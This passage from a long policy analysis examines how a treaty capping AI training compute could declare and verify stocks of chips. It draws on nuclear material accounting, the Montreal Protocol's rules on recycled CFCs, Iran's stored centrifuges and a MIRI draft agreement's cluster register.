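Researchers have shown that they can estimate how much plutonium a reactor made over its lifetime if it used graphite to slow neutrons. The neutrons that create plutonium in the fuel also alter trace elements in the graphite, such as boron. By measuring the ratios of those elements' isotopes, investigators can estimate the total neutron exposure, and from that the plutonium produced. Researchers have studied similar methods for heavy-water reactors and one type of enrichment plant. Investigators can use the results to check whether production records are plausible, but are unlikely to be able to confirm them exactly.

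South Africa is the main test of a full reconstruction of past production. It produced about 990 kg of HEU, of which about 480 kg went into its weapons programme. It had dismantled its weapons by the time it joined the NPT in 1991, and it gave the IAEA access to its materials, plants and production records. In 1993 the agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the records. The agency gained wider inspection powers in 2005, and in 2010 it concluded that it had found no sign of undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country.

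Even so, UNIDIR notes that some questions about this fairly small programme may remain unresolved. A simplified calculation shows why certainty is hard to reach. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into an enriched product and depleted waste, or tails, and the uranium-235 must balance:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails

If all 990 kg was enriched to 90% and the tails contained 0.3% uranium-235, the plant would have needed about 216 tonnes of natural uranium and left about 215 tonnes of tails. If the true average in the tails was 0.29%, the same feed would have yielded about 22 kg more uranium-235 than the records implied. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the recorded tails concentration could therefore hide nearly the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity of HEU, roughly enough for a bomb.

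Cooperation made up for some of this uncertainty. A former IAEA official described the South African work as a continuing dialogue about what further assurances the agency needed. Canada, which had made plutonium for the United States, supplied more than 300,000 pages of documents. The agency reached its conclusion about Canada in 2005, five years after the country accepted wider inspections. According to the study, the same work will probably take decades in the largest nuclear states. Some of it may be impossible, because inspectors cannot measure plutonium that a state has buried as waste or used up in nuclear tests.

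Honest first declarations can also be off by tens of tonnes. The United States initially said it had produced 994 tonnes of HEU and later corrected this to 1,045 tonnes, because the first figure came from management reports instead of material records. The study recommends that states face no penalties for such corrections in the open segment.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a tonne hidden in 1970 is still a tonne today, and its omission from an inventory is effectively permanent. An omission from a chip inventory should matter less with time, because chips break down and, as long as factories keep making better ones, faster models overtake them within years. A production halt would remove the second effect. An undeclared H100 would keep its rank until it failed, and better algorithms could make it more useful in the meantime.

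Chip inspectors have an advantage in telling old stock from new because a manufacturer's records can link a chip's serial number to its production date, and repackaging the chip doesn't change those records. Inspectors would still need to check the records, and would face a version of the South African problem. Factories make many chips on each silicon wafer and discard the faulty ones. If they had made 25 million chips and 80% worked, there would be 20 million good ones, and an error of one percentage point in that share would change the total by 250,000. Sales and shipping records could reduce this uncertainty, but there is no established equivalent of reactor graphite that would show how many operations a chip has performed.

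Deferred verification looks attractive for military and intelligence data centres. A state could declare how many chips of each model they contain, deposit a sealed list of serial numbers, and let inspectors check the chips as they leave. Chips wear out in years, so the final check would come much sooner than for warheads. But the state would probably object to the ban on additions, because without replacements its secret computing capacity would steadily shrink.

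How chips are used inside the closed segment is a bigger problem. The nuclear scheme accepts that material there is available for weapons and limits only the amount. A closed data centre with 10,000 H100s could carry out a new training run above the MIRI draft's limit every few days, and inspectors could miss the violation even if they correctly counted every chip that later left. Deferring verification could work for a cap on capacity, but a limit on training would need some other check while the chips were running.

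Ownership of the existing stock also differs. Russia and the United States hold about 86% of the world's fissile material, most of it in military programmes. Companies own most AI chips, and they keep invoices, maintenance logs and insurance records that a weapons programme would classify. They also routinely sell and rent chips across borders. Even the nuclear proposals leave a gap on transfers, because a production ban does not stop one nuclear-armed state from supplying another. Podvig cites estimates that more than half of Britain's HEU came from the United States. A party could add to its chip stock through transfers every month unless the agreement also controlled them.

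### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong model

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether because AI chips have many ordinary uses, private firms lead the field, and a finished model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. The NPT also divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, a bargain that few governments would want to repeat for a technology central to their economies. The treaty's parties also struggle to agree. Their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a single regional issue (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

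People who borrow only the verification methods, as Baker does in a study of nuclear arms control, can accept nearly all of this. Material balances and sealed declarations can work without a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and they could serve an agreement that applied the same limits to everyone. Because models can be copied, there is reason to control training before it happens, and counting chips is one way to do that.

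The reply is persuasive on technique, but the techniques have relied on political conditions. South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. Deferred verification needs a production ban and a long-term commitment to disarm. Better accounting could not have resolved the dispute that stalled the fissile-material talks, since Pakistan's complaint would stand even if every state's declaration were exact. A chip production halt that left existing chips with their owners would invite the same complaint from any country with a small stock. The Shannon mandate left the treatment of existing stock to negotiations that never began, so the parties to a compute agreement would probably have to settle how to treat existing chips before they accepted a cut-off.

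## How earlier agreements handled recycled material and spare equipment

Parties that have settled how to treat existing chips still need rules for chips that someone repairs, resells or keeps in reserve. Two earlier agreements had to deal with similar reuse. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and people can often recover these from old equipment and reuse them. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers left Iran with more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

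### The Montreal Protocol's arithmetic

The best-known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, and halons, which put out fires. The protocol limits how much of them a country may produce and consume in a year. The treaty text that Lawreader reproduces defines the two quantities like this:

production = amount made − amount destroyed by approved methods − amount used up in making other chemicals

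consumption = production + imports − exports

Parties weight each substance by its power to destroy ozone, much as analysts weight chips by speed.

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of a CFC, destroys 50 and turns 150 into other chemicals. Its production counts as 800 tonnes. If it also imports 100 tonnes and exports 300, its consumption is 600. The term "consumption" is a little misleading, because it includes newly made CFC that is still in a warehouse but not CFC that leaks from a ten-year-old refrigerator. The formulas measure a yearly flow and leave out opening and closing stocks, so inspectors can't check the figures by counting the stock on hand.

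Recycled and reused amounts do not count as production. They already counted in the year a factory made them, and counting them again would give owners a reason to release old gas instead of saving it.

At their first meeting, the parties decided to count imports and exports of used substances when calculating a country's consumption, as they did for new ones. The UN Environment Programme's *Decision IV/24* reversed this at the fourth meeting, in 1992. Under the old rule, a country at its limit that imported 100 tonnes of used gas had to give up 100 tonnes of new gas, while the exporting country gained room for 100 tonnes more. Under the new rule, the trade doesn't affect either country's consumption figure, except in developing countries' base-year figures, but both countries have to report it.

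The same decision defined three kinds of handling:

| Term | What happens to the gas | Nearest equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Someone collects and stores it during servicing or before disposal | Taking chips out of a server and storing them |
| Recycling | Someone reuses it after basic cleaning, often on site | Cleaning a working chip and reinstalling it |
| Reclamation | A plant reprocesses it to a specified standard of performance | Repairing a broken chip and testing it against its original rating |

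A gas has no parts, so nothing in the table matches a recycled component such as a reused processor die.

### New gas sold as recycled

Industrialised countries agreed to end CFC production for ordinary uses by the start of 1996, while developing countries could keep making them for years. Millions of refrigerators and cars in rich countries still needed CFC refills. Recycled CFCs were one of the few legal supplies left, so smugglers in the 1990s sold newly made CFCs as recycled. The size of this trade is hard to establish from official statistics because shipments that escaped detection were recorded as recycled gas.

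Chemical tests are of limited help in telling reclaimed gas from new gas. Reclamation aims to make old gas perform like new, so a pure sample could be either. A seller could also make new gas look used by adding a little oil.

A country with a consumption limit of zero might import 1,000 tonnes of gas labelled as recycled, of which 700 are new. It would report zero consumption, but its true consumption would be 700 tonnes. If the producing country's government recorded the factory's output honestly, the 700 tonnes would still count as production there, and the false label would prevent that government from subtracting them as exports. The world total would then be correct, but the consumption would be assigned to the producing country instead of the importer. If the factory also hid its output, the new gas would not appear in any country's figures.

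An outsider can test a claim that gas is recycled by asking where it came from. If a country exports 5,000 tonnes of reclaimed CFCs in a year and its reclamation plants can process only 2,000, at least 3,000 tonnes must be new, from storage or from somewhere else. The same check would work on chips. If a dealer offers 5,000 refurbished H100s, the previous owners' records should show 5,000 fewer.

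### Licences, export bans and halon banks

UNEP's *Decisions on Used Controlled Substances* includes another decision on trade in used substances, from 1994, but the parties only introduced a general duty to license the trade in a 1997 amendment. UNEP's *Article 4B* required each party to license imports and exports of "new, used, recycled and reclaimed" substances by 1 January 2000 or within three months of the article taking effect for that party, whichever was later. Developing countries could wait until 2002 or 2005 for some substances. The parties later extended licensing to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses, with a deadline of 2019.

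Licensing requires the seller to claim that a gas is recycled before the shipment leaves, although it does not prove the claim. It also gives the two governments records to compare. If the exporting country licensed 200 tonnes of recycled gas and the importing country licensed 900, someone has to explain the 700-tonne difference.

The 1997 amendment also dealt with countries that missed their phase-out date. If a country still can't stop producing a substance for its own market, apart from agreed essential uses, it must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed quantities of that substance, except for destruction, according to the text in a University of Oregon treaty database. New gas from a running factory could easily be relabelled as used, and the ban spares customs officers from testing individual cylinders.

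Under UNEP's *Decision I/12A*, a CFC counts as a controlled substance when it is in a storage cylinder but not when it is inside a manufactured product. A similar exemption for chips would be a mistake, because an importer could bring in finished servers, which would not count, and remove the chips.

With halons, the parties went further and made existing stock, held in equipment and stores and known as a halon bank, the first source of supply. According to UNEP's record of the 1992 meeting, they would permit new production for an essential use only if banked or recycled supplies fell short in quantity or quality. They also urged countries that imported recycled halons to apply essential-use criteria when deciding how to use them.

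A chip agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's rule on production. If a hospital needed eight accelerators, the regulator would first look for eight suitable ones in storage and approve new ones only if it found none. This would require knowing what is in storage, which the Montreal system was not built to measure. In 2025, 38 years after the protocol was signed, its parties commissioned a study of how much used and unwanted material exists.

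The protocol's exemption for reuse also depends on each kilogram of CFCs doing its damage only once, when it escapes, which recycling postpones or prevents. A chip can contribute to a prohibited training run every time someone switches it on, so a limit that left out reused chips would exempt the activity it is meant to control.

### Iran's surplus centrifuges

The 2015 deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is a closer model for chips because it limited machines, called centrifuges, rather than consumable material. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect them in groups called cascades.

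Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed and agreed to keep 6,104 of its oldest model, the IR-1, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. Iran could use 5,060 of these to enrich uranium at Natanz. The other 1,044 stayed at the underground site of Fordow, where Iran agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years. It could use up to 348 of them to make stable isotopes and take replacements from the idle ones.

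Iran removed the rest quickly, taking 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges out of one hall at Natanz in about four weeks, or roughly 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the total removed at more than 13,000. Iran stored them in Hall B at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring.

*Annex I*, the nuclear annex published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to remove the pipework, valves and frequency inverters that served its surplus centrifuges, and at Fordow the electrical cabling and vacuum pumps as well. Anyone who wanted to put the centrifuges back into service would have to rebuild the plant around them.

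Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a failed or damaged one of the same type, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure before Iran removed the machine. If 40 machines failed in a month, Iran could bring 40 from Hall B. The number installed stayed at 5,060 and the number in storage fell by 40. Inspectors could therefore apply a simple test:

machines taken from storage = confirmed failures

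Iran could replace failed equipment only with the same model, so it could not use failures to upgrade its plant. A chip agreement that allows one-for-one replacement without this condition lets computing power grow, because owners can replace failed chips with faster ones, as in the earlier example.

The annex also kept Iran from making new IR-1s while it had plenty of old ones. Iran could resume production only when the stored stock fell to 500 or below. It could then make IR-1s no faster than the average monthly failure rate, and the stock could not rise above 500. If 12,500 were in storage and 100 failed each month, the stock would take 120 months to reach 500. The limit of 5,060 lasted the same ten years, so Iran would not need to make another IR-1 during that time.

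The drawback of such a large store was that Iran kept the means to expand enrichment again. The IR-1s in Hall B outnumbered those enriching uranium by more than two to one. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* finds that neither ordinary wear nor sabotage at Natanz in April 2021 seems to have reduced the total much. Destroying the surplus would have slowed a later expansion, but the annex didn't require it.

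### What seals and cameras could do

A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or container, and a camera shows what happened while it was open. Together they give inspectors an unbroken record of where the machines have been, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, though they can't stop a government from taking the machines. If inspectors count the machines in a room once and the record stays intact, they don't have to count them again at every visit.

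Iran agreed to electronic seals at its nuclear sites that report their status to IAEA inspectors, and to daily inspector access at Natanz on request. Monitoring of the stored centrifuges was to continue for 15 years, five years longer than the limit of 5,060 operating centrifuges. The IAEA put the cost of verifying the whole deal and the wider inspection powers Iran had accepted at €10.4 million a year in 2025, roughly the price of 400 H100s.

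The annex also covered two centrifuge components for 20 years, because monitoring finished machines would have been of little use if Iran could build others in secret. The components were rotor tubes, which are the spinning cylinders inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between them. Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, including those already inside machines, and inspectors could count and number them. Iran also declared the equipment used to make them.

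The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that criticised the deal, objected in its *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* that Iran might be making large numbers of other centrifuge components without monitoring, which would let it build centrifuges quickly if it left the deal. The objection has some force, but inspectors can't track every component. A reasonable compromise is to track one that every centrifuge needs and that is hard to make. For AI chips, the obvious candidate is the processor die, since a workshop can replace a cooling plate or power supply far more easily.

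### What inspectors lost after 2021

The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in steps, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. Most cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement (IAEA 2022). The data stayed in Iran under seal, and the IAEA would get access to it only if Iran returned to the deal.

In June 2021 an incident at a component workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. The agency installed new cameras in December, but it said in a report published by Iran Watch that it could not be certain that nobody had made components there in the meantime.

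In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove the monitoring equipment, and the agency took down 27 cameras and its other devices. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that inspectors could no longer tell whether the stored centrifuges were still in storage, or whether Iran had used them only to replace failed ones. Inspectors had received no declarations of rotors and bellows since February 2021 and could not verify whether Iran had made any new IR-1 centrifuges.

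The agency still had regular access to the enrichment plants, so it could count the centrifuges there. On 31 August 2022 inspectors verified that 36 cascades of IR-1s and ten cascades of newer models were running at the main Natanz plant. Before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, the three enrichment plants then declared held more than 20,000 installed centrifuges. But those counts did not include machines that Iran had made or removed from storage and taken elsewhere, so even a complete count at declared sites could not show how many centrifuges Iran had.

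In September 2022, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's inventory with what it had been before the break in monitoring, even if Iran supplied full records and the sealed data proved complete. Three years later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that the agency would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges.

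The attacks made the accounting of Iran's centrifuges worse. They extensively damaged the underground halls at Natanz, but no inspector has been able to count the wreckage, so there are no grounds for removing the destroyed machines from the records. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA could give no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory because it had had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make, assemble and test the machines.

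IAEA inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites by mid-November 2026. They had also not entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, its first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

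The weakness was that so much knowledge depended on a record that one government could interrupt. It would be unfair to blame the storage rules, since the IAEA monitored Iran's commitments as agreed for more than three years before Iran began to abandon them, and everyone knew when monitoring stopped.

### Choices for reused and spare chips

The simplest rule is to count every working chip a party holds, whatever its age or history. Under a cap on capacity, a seller would gain nothing by passing off a new chip as an old one, since both would count against the same cap. A resale would move the chip from the seller's total to the buyer's, which is how the Montreal parties first decided to treat used gas. Broken chips would need a separate entry because they have no computing capacity now but could be repaired.

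A production halt permits old chips and forbids new ones, so inspectors would have to establish a chip's age. The burden of proof should be on the holder. A chip would count as old only if its serial number matched both a manufacturer's record from before the cut-off and an entry in some party's opening declaration. If a dealer sold 500 H100s as pre-cut-off stock and 60 of them appeared in no declaration, inspectors would treat those 60 as illicit until someone showed otherwise. This would be hard on honest owners with poor records, so they would need an amnesty for corrections, like the one UNIDIR suggests for nuclear declarations.

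Spare chips should be few and kept under seal. If a data centre runs 10,000 H100s and 5% of them fail each year, a year's supply of spares is 500 chips. Those could reach 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about 23 days. A stock of spares in the same proportion as Iran's would be about 25,000 chips, which could reach the limit in 11 hours. These times don't include powering and connecting the chips, so storing them apart from servers and networking equipment, as Iran's centrifuges were stored apart from their pipework, would add a delay. The seals would have to send an alarm as soon as someone broke them. Iran let inspectors service their equipment every three months, and a training run could finish long before a visit of that kind revealed a broken seal.

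After a break in monitoring, inspectors of chips would start in a better position than the IAEA did, provided that the serial numbers were hard to forge. If they recounted a store and found every registered chip, they would know that none of the old stock was missing. They would still have to allow for chips that someone had added:

possible hidden additions = monthly capacity to make or repair chips × months without monitoring + possible undeclared imports

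If a workshop can restore 200 chips a month and the gap lasts 16 months, about as long as the period covered by Iran's sealed recordings, the first term is 3,200 chips. A country with its own chip factories could have added far more. For a country without them, monitoring in the exporting countries would narrow the range.

No recount could show what the chips had computed during the gap. Sending camera recordings abroad in real time, perhaps encrypted and to a country both sides trusted, would at least preserve the footage up to a break. Military operators would probably object that the recordings revealed too much.

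Parties would also have to agree in advance who bears the remaining uncertainty. One option is to count all 3,200 possible chips against the limit of the party that ended monitoring, until its records show a lower number. That would discourage a government from switching off the cameras. But a government that had already done so would return to a smaller allowance, and might prefer to stay out.

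## Declaring the chips that already exist

Limits on spare, repaired and resold chips depend on an initial inventory that inspectors can compare with later holdings. The MIRI draft would require each party, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, to register every covered cluster on its territory and gather those clusters into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Parties would register the clusters with the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the agreement would create.

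### What goes into the register

Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or have been networked by their owner to work together. Location alone is enough, so boxed chips in a warehouse count as well as running ones. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building meet the definition of a covered cluster, but two do not.

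The memory test makes the limit stricter for some chips. An H200 computes at about the same speed as an H100 but, according to Epoch AI, has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes, which exceeds the limit of 1,280, so an owner could keep only nine outside a monitored site. The test is meant to stop people from training a large model across several small sets of chips.

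For a small university cluster, the entry might list an address, 64 H100s in eight servers, their serial numbers, and the cables that connect them. The cables matter because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so the same chips on slow connections would be far less useful for a prohibited run.

The draft doesn't require the entry to name the chips' owner or the customer renting them, or to state whether each chip works. These are odd omissions in a register of existing stock. Inspectors could get a chip's production date from its manufacturer, but only the holder can tell them that 12 of the 64 chips are broken. Without that record, nobody would notice if a workshop later repaired them.

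Parties also need to agree on what one chip is. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two processor dies in a single package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but Epoch AI worked out that he was counting dies, which made three million packages. A rack of 72 packages could appear as 72 chips in one country's register and 144 in another's.

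### Why the line is 16

A lower threshold would cover more hardware but would be harder to enforce, and Scher and colleagues admit that even a threshold of 16 chips will be a challenge. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The argument for a threshold as low as 16 H100s is that a prohibited run on that many chips would take two years, even at 8-bit speed. The same 16 chips could reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, in about a week, so small runs on unregistered chips would still be practical. The draft would let the Coalition Technical Body lower the threshold, perhaps to eight chips, on which a prohibited run would take four years.

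The registration threshold's weakness is that it applies to each cluster, so an owner can hold any number of chips in small sets. A company with 50 branch offices could keep 16 H100s in each and register none of its 800 chips, as long as the offices did not work together. If the company moved the chips into one room, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The draft forbids owners from splitting up clusters to avoid registration and from combining or rotating small sets. It also asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. The drafters considered requiring registration of every loose chip but decided against it because they expect few to remain once the clusters are registered.

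That expectation is hard to test in advance. Until someone tests it, the opening declaration covers only part of the existing stock, and the stock account needs an estimate of the chips below the threshold. Owners can also move chips below the threshold legally. If the owner of 24 H100s sells eight to a neighbour after the register closes, neither holding is a covered cluster, so the rule on transfers would have to apply to such sales.

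### The timetable and the sizes of clusters

The 120-day deadline in the main text conflicts with the size-based deadlines in an appendix to the same draft, which range from day 1 for the largest clusters to two years for those of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A party with an unregistered cluster of 50 H100-equivalents on day 200 would violate the main text but comply with the appendix, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

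Under the appendix's plan, national and international staff would go to the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. By day 10, investigators would be working through server makers' sales networks and interviewing people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would have extended the search to start-ups and research organisations. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would then continue until the end of the second year.

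This order makes sense if most chips are in a few very large clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which they fit to data from Pilz and colleagues. In such a distribution, the number of clusters larger than a size x falls as a power of x:

number of clusters larger than x ∝ 1 ÷ x^α

The exponent α determines how common small clusters are. As an illustration, suppose that α is 0.5, that clusters range from 16 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, and that they hold 20 million in total. These inputs are hypothetical, and they give the following pattern:

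| Deadline | Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Number of clusters | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | 320 | 16.1 million |
| Day 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 870 | 2.8 million |
| Day 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 2,760 | 870,000 |
| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | 6,050 | 240,000 |

On the first day, inspectors would deal with 3% of the clusters and 81% of the capacity. That fits the draft's claim that authorities could quickly register most chips, though not most clusters. The 240,000 H100-equivalents left until the second year would be more than 1,800 times the 129 that are enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. But they would be spread over about 6,000 places, so one cheat is unlikely to control many of them.

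The result depends heavily on α. If α were 1, only a third of the capacity would be in clusters above 10,000, and 3.8 million H100-equivalents would be left until the second year. A dataset of AI supercomputers presumably contains few clusters of 20 or 50 chips, so the curve is least reliable for these small clusters, which take longest to find.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

Large data centres could stay where they are, with their present owners, once inspectors had added seals and cameras. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to monitored sites. The owners would keep legal title and use the chips remotely, much as cloud customers do. To speed up the move, governments could subsidise electricity at these sites or buy the chips outright. The sites should be easy to reach, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

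Space could be a serious obstacle. In the illustration above, clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents add up to about 1.1 million. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 megawatts for every 10,000, they would need about 1.1 gigawatts of spare data-centre capacity. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in total at the end of 2025.

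Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parties might first have to build more capacity. Nobody could build a gigawatt of capacity in 120 days, so many owners would have to put their chips into monitored storage and wait. That would burden them much more than the remote access the draft promises, and would give owners of small clusters a reason not to declare their chips.

### Who would see the register

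Owners would report to their own government, which would send the register to the Coalition Technical Body. The Body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China so that each could run its own verification effort. Other parties would not be guaranteed this information. The Body would have to protect commercial and state secrets under a rule similar to that of the IAEA, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

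Military data centres would also have to declare their location and chips for the register, though the draft would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. A third country would therefore be telling Washington and Beijing where its military computers are. It might hesitate, because the draft also permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues think chips are easier to disable when they are gathered in a few places.

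Baker thinks governments could accept disclosing locations. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The START I treaty of 1991 put coordinates and site diagrams in a classified side agreement, which a chip treaty could copy. The precedent is good but imperfect, because a missile submarine can still hide at sea after its owner declares its home port, while a data centre stays at its declared address.

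Baker favours a different kind of chip account, which builds on work by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Mechanisms in the chips would help show what their owners were training, ideally without exposing private data. Inspectors would have to detect three kinds of cheating: diverting chips to undeclared places, running them there, and tampering with the mechanisms in chips at known sites. Because of the third, the account would have to cover whether each chip has been tampered with, while the MIRI register records only what the chip is and where it is.

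Existing chips are poorly suited to this because their security features would probably not withstand an attack by a government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand one would take two to five years to develop. They think owners could retrofit old chips in another one or two years if the chips were already on record. Either approach would have to start with a plain register of existing chips.

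### Checking a declaration against sales records

A party could leave chips off its list, but comparing the list with sellers' records could reveal the omission. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. National authorities would see all the records, while international inspectors might examine only samples. They argue that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

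Suppose Nvidia's books show 8,000 H100s going to a server maker. The server maker's books show 1,000 eight-chip servers going to a distributor abroad, and customs data confirm that 1,000 servers arrived. The distributor sold 900 to a cloud company and 100 to a reseller. If the cloud company registers 7,200 chips, its entry matches the sales records. Inspectors would ask the reseller for its customers' names, and the other 800 chips should appear in those customers' registers.

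The trail is usually weakest at that last step. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a trade with a few major distributors and many small resellers scattered around the world. They suggest following a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, because following every chip would be impossible. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, since people can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, and it would work mainly against cheats of low to moderate skill.

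American customs data would help, since exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can see these filings, but they are not public, so the US government would have to share them for use under a treaty. Export records also show the total a buyer has received, which may be more than it still has. If a company imported 5,000 chips in 2023 and registers 4,600 now, it may have sold, scrapped or hidden the other 400, and it would have to provide documents to support its explanation.

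Rental contracts offer another check on what operators declare. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that it was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If owners and renters both registered the same chips, those chips would be counted twice. It would be sensible for the site's operator to register the serial numbers and for the renter to state only how much capacity it rents and from whom. To hide a whole building, an operator would then need its customers to lie too.

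None of these comparisons would reveal chips smuggled outside the recorded trade, so finding chips with no known owner requires other methods. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

### Estimating the world stock

If every country's declaration were complete, together they should come close to the number of chips ever sold, minus those destroyed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public attempt to estimate that number. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the method is:

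number of chips = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its AI hardware revenue each quarter but rarely breaks it down by model, so Epoch AI estimates each model's share from the company's remarks to investors and takes prices from press and analyst reports. It estimates that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, brought in about $126 billion outside China. The number of chips this represents depends heavily on the assumed price, with 4.2 million at $30,000 a chip and 5 million at $25,000.

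Huang's public figures made it possible to test Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's chip sales. He said that Nvidia had sold four million Hopper chips up to October 2025, while the model gave 4.3 million. For Blackwell, the model gave 2.54 million, about 15% below the correct figure of three million. These figures all count physical chips and exclude sales to China. Other makers disclose less, so Epoch AI estimates Google's numbers from the revenue of Google's supplier Broadcom and relies on outside analysts for Huawei's.

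Epoch AI's totals are in its 8-bit H100-equivalents, which can differ greatly from the number of physical chips. One row of its data, for the older A100 in early 2022, lists 147,645 physical chips but only 46,554 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that China's Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

The latest estimate is that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, roughly half of them that year. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" closely matches this, so it probably also counts H100-equivalents. The estimate has risen quickly since January 2026, when The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of just over 15 million.

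Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming that chips start operating three months after they are sold. Another four million that had been sold would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. A declaration that listed only working data centres would miss about a fifth of the stock.

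Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. The same range around the world total would be 13 to 30 million. The true range may be narrower because errors for different companies can cancel out, but a mistake about prices that affected every company's estimate would not cancel out. The total also leaves out gaming chips and several smaller makers of AI chips, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of world capacity.

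Epoch AI's total still includes retired chips. It assumes that a chip lasts three to six years but does not subtract any, because sales have grown so fast that the early years hardly matter. Rough arithmetic supports this. Nvidia's AI hardware revenue in the year to January 2023 was about $11 billion. If all of it came from A100s at $12,000 each, that was about 900,000 chips, or 280,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1.4% of the present total. That share is too small to matter to someone studying the industry, but a treaty inspectorate would want to know where 900,000 ageing chips had gone, since a repair shop might get some of them working again.

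An estimate this loose can expose only a very large omission. If the world's declarations added up to eight million H100-equivalents, someone would clearly be lying, but if they added up to 18 million, the estimate could not show whether two million were missing. The estimate is more useful for deciding where to look first. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could check most of the world's capacity against the accounts of these firms, which answer to auditors and shareholders.

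### Inventory records that US rules already require

Some data centres outside the United States already keep the kind of register a treaty would need. Under a US scheme for "validated end users", approved data centres can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald described these duties as current in September 2026. The general record-keeping rules for exporters do not require inventory logs, so for most exported chips, BIS knows what was shipped but not which chips are still where they were sent.

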